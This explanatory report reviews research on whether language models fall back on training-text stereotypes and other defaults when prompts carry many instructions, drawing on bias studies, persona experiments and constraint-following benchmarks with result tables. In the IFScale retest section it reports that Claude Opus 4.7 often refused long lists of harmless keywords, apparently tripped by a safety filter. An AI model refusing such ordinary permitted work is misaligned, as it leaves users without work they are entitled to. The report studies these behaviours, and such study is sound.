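# Do language models revert to corpus stereotypes as instruction load grows?

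## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. People steer them with a prompt, the text a model receives before it begins to write. A prompt often contains a list of instructions, such as rules to follow, a style to keep, or the traits of a character. Models follow these instructions less reliably as the list grows, but it is less clear what they write instead when they miss one. One suspicion is that the output reverts to patterns from the training text, including social stereotypes, and that this happens more when a prompt contains many instructions, when a lot of other text surrounds them, or when a conversation has run for many turns.

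Suppose a writer asks a model for a short story and gives only one requirement, that the main character be a male nurse who is brusque and loves boxing. This description goes against a common stereotype of nurses as gentle women. The writer then puts the same line in a brief with thirty other requirements, such as that the story be in the present tense, stay under 900 words, and take place in Leeds during a storm. The line about the nurse has not changed, and none of the other requirements contradicts it.

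Reversion means that a model's output moves toward what it would have written by default, despite an instruction to write something else. In the stories from the long brief, the nurse would more often be "she", or he would stay a man but speak softly and hold patients' hands, with his boxing reduced to a pair of gloves in a locker. Because the same prompt gives different stories on different runs, the evidence would have to be a change in proportions across many stories from both briefs. The direction of that change matters as much as its size. If the nurse became a robot, the model would have failed to follow the instruction without reverting to the stereotype.

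Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes a similar case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to write a love story about a nurse. Even when the story opened with the nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot so that the nurse turned out to be a woman. The prompt was short, so instruction load did not cause this.

A constraint in a brief is one checkable requirement on the output, such as the 900-word limit. A trait is a characteristic that the prompt assigns to the model or to someone it portrays, and a persona is the whole set of such traits. The nurse is a persona with three traits: he is male, brusque and fond of boxing.

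### Why a prompt shifts probabilities

Developers build chat models in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a *base model*, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary after any opening. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

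These probabilities follow the training text. If the corpus pairs "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", then "she" tends to get the higher probability, although nobody wrote a rule about nurses. The model can still produce the rarer pattern. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who can portray many characters, since predicting a story well requires some model of what the people in it believe and want. Such an author can write a brusque male nurse, though he is a less likely character than a kind female one.

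A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, so it may follow a request for a story with more requests for stories. Later training changes this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how a model responds, including its format and persona, more than adding new ability. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores often come from a second model fitted to people's rankings of answers. These stages produce both the ability to follow instructions and the helpful, even-tempered manner familiar from chat assistants.

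Both stages reshape the probabilities that pretraining produced. Neither adds a separate checklist that forces the story to match the brief. The line about the nurse therefore works as evidence about what kind of text should follow, and other evidence can outweigh it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this in the form of Bayes' rule. For a behaviour *c*, its absence *c′* and a context *x*:

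log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the starting odds, which come from training, and the second is the evidence in the context. The two add, so a requested output that starts out improbable needs more evidence from the context to become likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model told nothing about the nurse would write a man in 5 stories out of 100, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the words "male nurse" multiply those odds by 1,000, they rise to about 53 to 1, and 98 stories in 100 have a man. If load weakens the words so that they multiply the odds by only 20, the odds are about even, and only about half of the stories have a man. An equally weak request for a female nurse would raise the odds of a woman from 19 to 1 to 380 to 1, so more than 99 stories in 100 would have a woman. The male nurse is a *request against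 the default*, an instruction for something the model would rarely produce unprompted. On this account, such requests can fail first without any special mechanism for stereotypes.

Bigelow and colleagues developed their model for contexts with up to 128 example exchanges, so applying it to a single written instruction is an extension. Log odds are still a practical unit because they let researchers see a request's effect weakening before the most likely answer changes. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a persona as the change in the log odds between two answers when one attribute of the persona changes.

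To turn probabilities into a story, the model picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. If it picks "she" for the nurse in the second sentence, it predicts every later sentence from a story about a woman. One unlikely error can therefore settle the nurse's sex for the remaining 850 words.

### The forms of instruction load

Instruction load is how much a prompt requires the model to handle at once. It takes several forms, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

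The number of instructions is the simplest form of instruction load. One of the writer's two briefs has one requirement, and the other has thirty-one. A parallel task is a second job that the model must do in the same answer, such as solving a chain of arithmetic problems while following the brief. It can make the work harder without adding requirements to the story.

Context length is the amount of text the model has in front of it. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that researchers use "context" in several senses. Broadly, it covers the standing instructions, the user's request, earlier replies, tool results and the rest of the conversation. The context window is the most text a model can process at once. *You don't need long context* calls a context "long" only when it approaches a significant fraction of the window in many leading models, about 256,000 tokens or more. A brief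 of thirty-one lines runs to several hundred tokens, so it contains many instructions but very little context. Two novels pasted above the single line about the nurse would give the model a lot of context but few instructions.

Conversation length is the number of turns the user and model have exchanged. A long conversation also makes a long context, but much of that context is the model's own earlier output. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that details from far back may have less influence on the next output as the context grows, and that accumulated chat turns can clutter the context.

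These forms are hard to separate in an experiment. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that instructions usually differ in kind and difficulty and apply to one coherent text, so a longer list is also a different and harder task. The thirty extra lines in the writer's brief raise the number of instructions, but they also lengthen the prompt, and some may bear on the nurse indirectly. For example, a scene in which he comforts his daughter during the storm does not contradict "brusque", but it makes tenderness more likely. A fair comparison would need thirty extra requirements with no bearing on his character, and a control brief padded to the same length with text that requires nothing. Kutomanov instead uses a meaningless text in which each instruction replaces one word with another, so that all the instructions are alike and a program can check every one. This isolates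 the number of instructions but leaves no room for a stereotype.

### Three sources of a default

A default is what a model produces on some dimension when the prompt leaves that dimension open. If a prompt asks only for "a story about a nurse", the model still supplies the nurse's sex and manner, and a count over several hundred such stories would give the default for each. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) call a model's unsteered behaviour its base profile. Their steerability index is the distance a prompt moves the profile toward the requested extreme, divided by the distance between the two extremes. It is negative when the behaviour moves away from the requested extreme. They also distinguish two reasons why a request may fall short. The model may start far from the target, or prompting may have little effect in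 that direction even where there is room to move.

Defaults come from at least three places, and the nurse could revert to any of them.

A corpus stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait that is common in the training text and that the model reproduces. It differs from a fact about the world. Most nurses are women, but the six image generators in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew every nurse as a woman.

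The assistant default is the manner and values that a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it a persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe it as a helpful identity that developers cultivate after pretraining. They associate it with traits such as transparent, grounded and flexible, and place enigmatic, subversive and dramatic at the opposite end of the axis. This default can counteract a corpus stereotype. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". The model offered five versions, alternating between "she" and "he". When the researchers amplified an internal feature they had labelled as awareness of gender bias, the model instead answered that the sentence typically continues with "she" or "her", and went on to discuss the stereotype. The model had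 retained the association from the corpus, even though its default answer alternated the pronouns.

The remaining source is text already in the context, which models tend to continue with similar text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes part of the mechanism, which uses pairs of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, the right continuation is C. A head in an early layer marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of C is marked with B. At the final B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of C. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism in larger models is more complex but still works by matching an earlier passage and retrieving what followed it.

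Whole habits can carry over as well as single tokens. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term carryover effect for cases where a behaviour that has occurred once in a conversation becomes more likely to occur again. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses "context pollution" for errors and quirks of style that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. One of its examples involves neither a stereotype nor an assistant manner. A user asks for code that plots data with one method, then later asks for a different method. The model switches methods but keeps a setting from the old one, which introduces a bug.

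Imitation can preserve a trait as easily as erode it, depending on the text being imitated. If a nurse has been brusque for three pages, a model is more likely to write her as brusque on the fourth, and the same holds if she has been gentle. To distinguish imitation from a model's own habits, researchers can change its conversation partner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, do this by having each model debate a copy of itself and then a different model.

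The nurse's three traits don't work equally well as tests of whether the model reverts to stereotype. "Brusque" contradicts both the stereotype of the caring nurse and the assistant's own patient, diplomatic manner, so either could explain a softened nurse. "Male" contradicts the corpus stereotype, but an assistant trained toward balance might choose a man half the time. An ordinary story about a nurse would not mention boxing, so a story that leaves it out looks the same whether the model dropped the instruction or moved toward its default.

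### Three claims in one question

"Do language models revert to corpus stereotypes as instruction load grows?" contains three claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

The *compliance claim* is that models meet fewer of the requests in a prompt as instruction load grows. It concerns only whether the output matches the requests, for example whether the nurse in a story fits the description in the prompt.

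The *replacement claim* is that the default takes the place of a lost trait. But the model might instead give the nurse a limp that the writer intended for a patient, or exaggerate him into a thug. Any of these could lower compliance, so we can't tell which one happened from a score that records only whether the trait is present.

The *stereotype claim* is that the default in question is a social stereotype. If long briefs produce nurses who are still men but have become patient and diplomatic, the replacement claim holds but the stereotype claim may fail, because the assistant default would explain the change equally well. The stereotype claim could also be true when load has no effect. A model that turns the nurse into a woman as often with one requirement as with thirty-one has a stereotype problem that shortening the brief will not fix.

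Which claim matters most depends on the use. Companies that build products on language models write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation. Kutomanov describes system prompts for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) as long and mixed, with requirements on form, content and style alongside tool descriptions and conditional rules. People who write these prompts need the compliance claim settled first, because any lost rule is a fault whatever replaces it. The replacement claim bears on how easily they would notice the loss. If the model falls back on its default, the output stays fluent and polite, so a missing rule is hard to spot by reading.

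The stereotype claim matters more to researchers who simulate survey respondents by prompting models to answer as particular kinds of people. Zhou and colleagues mention pilot surveys, replications of experiments and social simulations among the uses of this method. Real populations include many people whose views are unusual for their group. If the simulated versions of these people give more stereotypical answers, the groups in the sample will look more uniform and further apart than the real ones. Adding detail to each profile is a natural remedy, but it also gives the model more traits to maintain.

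For someone who commissions fiction, the trait that goes against the stereotype is often the point of the character. A story that meets thirty of thirty-one requirements would score well on most measures of compliance, even if the requirement it missed was the nurse's atypical trait.

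## Stereotyped defaults, and requests that contradict them

If a model drops a requested trait when given a long brief, we can blame the brief only if the model would have kept the trait with a short one. Several experiments test models on prompts of a sentence or two, where instruction load is very low. Some leave a trait unspecified and record what the model supplies, while others specify the trait and check whether it appears.

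### What models supply unasked

Early evidence came from *Marked Personas* (2023), in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to portray imagined members of various demographic groups, then looked for words that distinguished one group's portraits from another's. The models' portraits contained more stereotypes than portraits that people wrote for the same prompts. The comparison matters because people write stereotyped descriptions too.

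Those models are several generations old. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and one situation, such as a job interview. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and chose the character's other attributes. Three language models then recorded each character's profile on 19 dimensions, such as age and line of work.

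To find associations in about 650,000 stories, the researchers compared how often a trait appeared with a given attribute and how often it appeared overall:

lift = P(trait | attribute) / P(trait)

They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, then asked 247 people in the UK which pairs reinforce a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 pairs that the raters judged harmful, along with about 200 benign ones. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with creative work, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. More capable models, as rated on a public leaderboard, produced slightly more harmful pairs, although the latest models score almost perfectly on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias.

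But lift is a relative measure. If 2% of all characters and 5% of Jewish characters worked in finance, the lift would be 2.5, but a Jewish character in finance would still be rare. The results show that corpus stereotypes survive in current models, but not that the stereotyped character is usually the default.

Defaults also vary with the rest of the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues found that roughly half of a model's harmful pairs appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had models choose between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option while varying the place, year and audience in the prompt. Four of the six models tested on the full set of variations chose the stereotypical option significantly more often when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030, by up to 9 percentage points. The prompts asked which option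 most people would consider typical, so the shift may reflect information about past attitudes more than what the models would write unasked. Even so, a general figure for "nurses" may not predict how a model portrays the nurse in a particular story.

### Defaults that run against the stereotype

A default can differ from the stereotype or reverse it. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators. A face classifier labelled 76.4% of the pictures as men. This share did not fall steadily in newer generations. From oldest to newest, it was 77%, 77%, 81% and 70%.

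Gupta and Brown classed half of the occupations as historically female, and even for those, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. About 82% of social workers in the United States are women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew women in only 22% of its pictures of social workers. The occupational stereotype would have produced mostly women, but these generators had a general default toward men, which outweighed the stereotype in some occupations. A request for a female social worker would agree with the stereotype and contradict the default.

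Chat models' stories about workers often feature more women than men. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models on 106 occupations and found women in 65% to more than 80% of the stories, depending on the model. The share of men was lower than both US labour statistics and people's ratings of how male each occupation seems would suggest. The gender balance still varied by occupation, with women in at least 80% of stories for 35 occupations and men in at least 80% for 5. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) also reports that models over-represented women more often than men, though the average difference across its 25 occupations was only about 2%.

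A corpus stereotype does not easily explain why the share of women would exceed both their share of the workforce and what people believe that share to be. Training after pretraining is a more likely cause, because developers know that researchers and journalists test stories about doctors and nurses. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) chose talking animals for *Neutrality Bites* because they guessed that developers had paid them less attention. They gave six models the opening of a story about a bear, a mouse or another animal of unstated sex. Of the 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns for the animal, 2.2% used feminine pronouns, and the rest used neutral pronouns or none. When about 1,300 people completed a nearly identical opening, 39.9% wrote a masculine animal and 13.4% a feminine one.

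Models tended to write women in stories about workers, but in stories about animals they wrote far fewer female characters than people did. Later training may have targeted familiar cases, but this is an inference, because these studies compared finished models and did not test the same model before and after each stage of training.

Other traits in a prompt can shift the default too. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for simple children's stories. Without further instruction, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Adding a trait that psychologists class as stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, moved the balance toward women, and adding a stereotypically masculine one, such as assertiveness, moved it toward men. Asking for a brusque nurse may therefore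 make a model somewhat more likely to write a man, even before the prompt mentions the nurse's sex.

### One scene with three requests

To detect reversion, researchers need to know what a model produces for the same scene when the prompt leaves a trait open and when it names the trait. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what image generators produce in both cases.

The prompts come from two collections of sentence pairs in which people had recorded stereotypes. A language model turned each pair into three prompts for one scene. The neutral prompt might ask for a mover helping with relocation, the stereotype prompt for a man mover, and the anti-stereotype prompt for a woman mover. Other triplets contrast a smart chess player with a dumb one, or a Christian serving charity meals with an atheist doing the same. The prompts average nine or ten words.

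Qwen-Image, an open image generator, generated three images for each prompt, each starting from different random noise. A separate model, without access to the prompt, then classified each image as showing one of the two attributes or neither.

On neutral prompts, 52% of the pictures showed the stereotypical attribute and 5% its opposite. Qwen-Image drew requested attributes in 72% of pictures when they matched the stereotype and in 48% when they contradicted it. This 24-percentage-point difference is a *congruence gap*, meaning compliance with requests that agree with the default minus compliance with requests that contradict it.

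Dai and colleagues then grouped the scenes by how strong the default was, measured by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. They did the same with pictures from a second generator, Stable Diffusion 3.

| Generator | Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests met | Anti-stereotype requests met | Anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
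| Qwen-Image | 0 of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 3 of 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0 of 3 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3 of 3 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Where its default was strongest, Qwen-Image met 97% of stereotype requests and 54% of anti-stereotype requests. In 31% of the pictures for anti-stereotype requests, it drew the stereotype instead. These pictures are the clearest sign of reversion, because they show what the model would have drawn without the request. Where there was no default, failed requests mostly produced neither attribute.

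The 97% is weak evidence of how well the generator follows instructions, because a generator that ignored the added word would score about as well in those scenes. The gap grew as the default strengthened because compliance with stereotype requests rose almost to 100%, while compliance with anti-stereotype requests rose from 39% to 53% and stayed there. Both rates rose partly because some attributes, such as sexual orientation, are hard to draw or to recognise. Scenes with such attributes tend to fall in the group with no default, where both requests often fail.

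The explicit requests still had a large effect. Across all scenes, the stereotype outnumbered its opposite by about ten to one on neutral prompts, but on anti-stereotype prompts the requested attribute outnumbered the stereotype by almost three to one.

#### How the selection of scenes affects the figures

The 52% is not a rate for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues deliberately kept scenes that had a stereotyped default. Two models scored every picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. For neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures with scores *n*, *s* and *a*, the researchers calculated

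lean = |n − a| − |n − s|

A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype picture than to the anti-stereotype one. A scene was kept if its average lean over the three seeds was positive for either model, which left 1,831 of 4,705 scenes.

Some scenes could have passed by luck, since three pictures are a small sample. To check, the researchers redrew 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones with new seeds. With the new seeds, 61% of the kept scenes leaned toward the stereotype, down from 87% with the original seeds. Only 9% of the rejected scenes leaned that way. Luck had therefore inflated the measured default, but most of the default persisted.

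The congruence gap did not shrink on the new seeds. In scenes whose original neutral pictures had all shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image now met 98% of stereotype requests and 52% of anti-stereotype requests. It produced the stereotype for 32% of the anti-stereotype requests.

The gap also appears in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to choose the scenes, so it is not specific to Qwen-Image. Stable Diffusion 3's results were also more extreme. Where its default was strongest, anti-stereotype requests produced the stereotype more often than the requested attribute.

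The exact figures depend on the model that labels the pictures. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Qwen-Image met 59% of anti-stereotype requests in the strongest group, and 23% produced the stereotype. The comparison is also correlational, and scenes with strong defaults may differ in other ways. For example, a cross can identify a Christian, but there is no equally simple sign for an atheist. That difficulty can't explain why Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture for "a woman mover helping with relocation", since a woman is as easy to draw as a man.

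### Personas that contradict survey patterns

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, ran a similar comparison for text. They used Pew Research Center surveys to choose twenty opinions that liberals and conservatives support at widely different rates, and did the same for Black and white people and for men and women.

Each persona combined one group with one opinion. It was *incongruous* if survey respondents in the group were less likely than others to hold the opinion. One example is a conservative who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Such people are common in aggregate, since 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

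Seven models wrote statements that each persona would agree with but others might not, with 50 samples per persona. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting either the assigned opinion or the opposite one. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4's labels closely matched those of human annotators.

| Topic | Opinion only | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Congruence gap |
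|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The three gaps average 9.7 percentage points, reported as 9.7% in the paper's abstract. Compared with the "opinion only" column, adding a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference, while adding a group that usually rejects it lowered the result by almost 16 points in politics. The prompt still stated the opinion in full, but the group label worked as evidence for the opposite view.

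Liu and colleagues also asked the models the survey questions directly, to test whether the models' own opinions could explain the failures. Models were easier to steer toward the answer they had favoured in 51.5% of cases, which is close to chance. This suggests that the failures come from an association between group and opinion rather than from the assistant default. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback were still more steerable overall than those with supervised fine-tuning alone, especially toward opinions associated with liberals and women.

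GPT-4 had to assign every statement, even a vague one, to one of two opposed opinions, so a low score does not prove that the model wrote the stereotypical view each time. The averages hide differences between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% on congruous political personas and 83.5% on incongruous ones, but had no gap on gender. Its statements were also the least varied of any model's, so it held the assigned opinion partly by repeating a narrow set of arguments.

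Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Later evidence is indirect and does not show how a current model handles two traits that rarely occur together. Le Jeune and colleagues found that recent models still associate groups with traits, which could produce such a gap. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports that three instruction-tuned models followed prompts for a single personality trait, but that these personas did not reliably reduce social bias and sometimes increased it. A model can therefore adopt the trait it was given and keep its other defaults.

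### Habits that have nothing to do with social groups

Programming tasks allow a comparison that doesn't involve social groups. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models 12 programming tasks with six constraints each. Before the experiment, Tang marked two constraints in each task as counter-intuitive, meaning they ruled out the approach a model would probably take. Across 247 completed runs, models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones. Writing the constraints as terse tags or as full sentences made no detectable difference.

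Most of the gap came from two rules about styling web pages. Of the 47 failures, 36 occurred when models had to either put styling in separate files called CSS Modules or avoid writing it inline, next to the elements it applies to. Models broke one rule in 81% of runs and the other in 90%, usually by writing the styling inline. One of these tasks also required a single output file, which conflicted with the styling rule, and Tang attributes five further failures to that conflict.

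Tang then tried eight other prohibitions with a single model. The model never broke seven of them, including a ban on f-strings, a very common way to format text in Python. It broke the eighth, a ban on the standard Python library urllib, in all nine runs. It wrote the network connection by hand, as the rule required, but then imported part of urllib to split up the web address.

The 9-point average thus combines a few rules that models nearly always broke with many that they nearly always followed. This split also shows the risk of guessing in advance which requests oppose a default, as Tang did. Dai and colleagues instead measured what the generator did with a neutral prompt.

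Reversed instructions test a different habit, giving the right answer. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return double the answer to a sum. They counted only items the model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. Their failure rate is the share of those items on which the model still gave the correct answer under the new instruction.

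Five sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5, were tested without reasoning before answering. On reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model failed on 96% of items and the largest on 4%. On short informal texts expressing positive or negative sentiment, the failure rate fell from 96% to 3%. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model failed more often than the next largest, on 18% of items compared with 5%.

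At intermediate model sizes, the failure rate depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On sentences from financial news, the second-largest model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three versions of the instruction, so a study that used only one version could have reported a very different result.

Stronger models can show the same kind of failure. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on short logic problems that redefined familiar symbols. One problem defined AB to mean A + B, but two of the three models still simplified the expression by the usual rule for AB. Accuracy on problems of this kind was 86%, 86% and 71%, but the whole test had only 30 prompts, so these figures represent one or two errors per model.

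### Whether a stereotype is a special case

The results for code and reversed instructions resemble the results for people. Models almost always satisfy requests that agree with a habit, less reliably satisfy requests that go against it, and often produce the habitual output when they fail. The log-odds account predicts this for any output that starts out improbable, whatever its subject. On this evidence, a corpus stereotype is one kind of strong default, distinguished by its content. None of these experiments shows a separate mechanism for social groups.

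Stories about workers could better separate the effect of a model's defaults from the effect of stereotypes. Suppose a chat model makes most of its engineers women when the prompt doesn't specify their sex. A request for a male engineer then matches the stereotype but contradicts the default. If the model tends to revert to its defaults, it should fail on requests for a male engineer more often than on requests for a female one. If stereotypes have a separate effect, that difference should shrink or reverse. The studies of gender in stories measured only what models write when the prompt leaves sex unspecified, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

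Larger Qwen3.5 models were much better at following reversed instructions, while Le Jeune and colleagues found no fewer harmful associations in more capable models. These results do not show that model size affects stereotypes differently from other habits, because the first is about whether a model departs from a habit when told to, and the second is about what it does when told nothing. A model could improve greatly on the first measure and not at all on the second.

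A fair comparison would give the same model requests that contradict social and non-social defaults of equal measured strength. Otherwise, if the model failed more often when asked for a male nurse than when asked to avoid a code library, the reason could simply be that its default about nurses was stronger.

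## How compliance falls as instructions are added

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two requests at a time. To test longer lists, researchers keep the task the same, add constraints and check the answers, usually with a program. They report the *per-constraint rate*, which is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet, and the *joint success rate*, which is the share of answers that meet all of their constraints.

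Joint success, the share of outputs that meet every instruction, falls as a list grows even if the model follows each instruction as well as before. Suppose a model meets each of the thirty-one requirements in the writer's brief 95% of the time, and its failures are independent. Only about 20% of its stories will meet all thirty-one (0.95^31 ≈ 0.20), but the nurse will still be a man in 95% of all its stories, the same as with the one-line brief. A drop in joint success is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less likely to follow any particular instruction, unless the rate for that instruction also falls.

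### Up to ten instructions

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added between one and ten instructions to the same 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. The instructions were compatible with one another and concerned features that a program can check, including length, keywords, letter case and punctuation. As the list grew, models followed a smaller share of the instructions and were less likely to follow all of them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed 94% of instructions when given one and 85% when given ten, while the share of its responses that followed every instruction fell from 94% to 21%.

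Multiplication accounts for these figures well, since 0.85^10 is about 0.20. If GPT-4o had kept meeting 94% of individual instructions, multiplication alone would still have cut the share of ten-instruction answers that met them all to about 54%. The drop in the per-instruction rate from 94% to 85% lowered that share further, to 21%.

When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers instead of a program, it passed 82% of those with five instructions, compared with the program's 57%. With ten instructions, GPT-4o passed 66%. Studies that rely on a model as judge may therefore understate the decline, especially for long lists.

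The same researchers gave models 500 short Python problems with up to six style rules. Kutomanov points out that compliance with one rule, a limit on line length, fell sharply when the others were added. When it was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it in 97% and 99% of cases. With five other rules, they followed it in 2% and 20%. Two of those rules required a licence notice and a written description of each function, which add lines of prose that can easily exceed the limit. The drop probably depends more on which rules were added than on how many.

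This kind of tension may be common. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also tested up to ten instructions and found that growing conflict among them was an important factor in the decline. The paper introduces a tool that scores the conflict in a prompt, so that developers can estimate how much another instruction will reduce compliance.

### Hundreds of keywords

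Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested a simpler kind of instruction in much larger numbers. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes a list of 10 to 500 exact words, taken from American companies' annual filings. The researchers repeated the request if a model returned a bare list of words, a refusal or an incoherent report, so the scores describe readable reports.

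"How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?" (2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included every word on a list. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 68% of the words when the list had 500. As the list grew, some models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped, some declined steadily, and some fell steeply at first and then levelled off.

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Shape |
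|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | Threshold |
| o3, high effort | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | Threshold |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | Linear |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% | Exponential |

The percentages in the last row fall, but the number of words included barely changes. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 43 words from a list of 100, 42 from a list of 250 and 43 from a list of 500, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98 words to 212 and then 344. Haiku also took about the same time to write each report, which suggests that its reports stayed about the same length. If so, the model kept to its default report length and left out the keywords that did not fit.

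Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished omissions, where a required word is missing, from modifications, where a variant replaces it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Short lists of required words produced a mixture of the two, but long lists produced mostly omissions. Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer omissions than modifications with 50 words, but six times as many omissions as modifications with 500. Words late in the list also went missing more often than early ones. This bias peaked at around 150 to 200 words, then shrank as errors spread over the whole list.

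The 68% figure is out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, published in May 2026 by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test. Three of the original models gave curves close to the published ones. Newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize switched to a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and omitted nearly half of a list of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 omitted about half of a list of 5,000, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at that length, apart from one dip at 4,000.

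The newer models also failed in new ways, none of which was a reversion to an ordinary business report. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused long lists, apparently because some combination of harmless words triggered a safety filter. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes began a report and then stopped with a message that it could not fit in so many terms.

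### Long lists of mixed rules

A keyword instruction requires only that a word appear once, anywhere in the text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested a more varied list of rules in July 2026. Models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and each model wrote 160 essays at each list length. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words.

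| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

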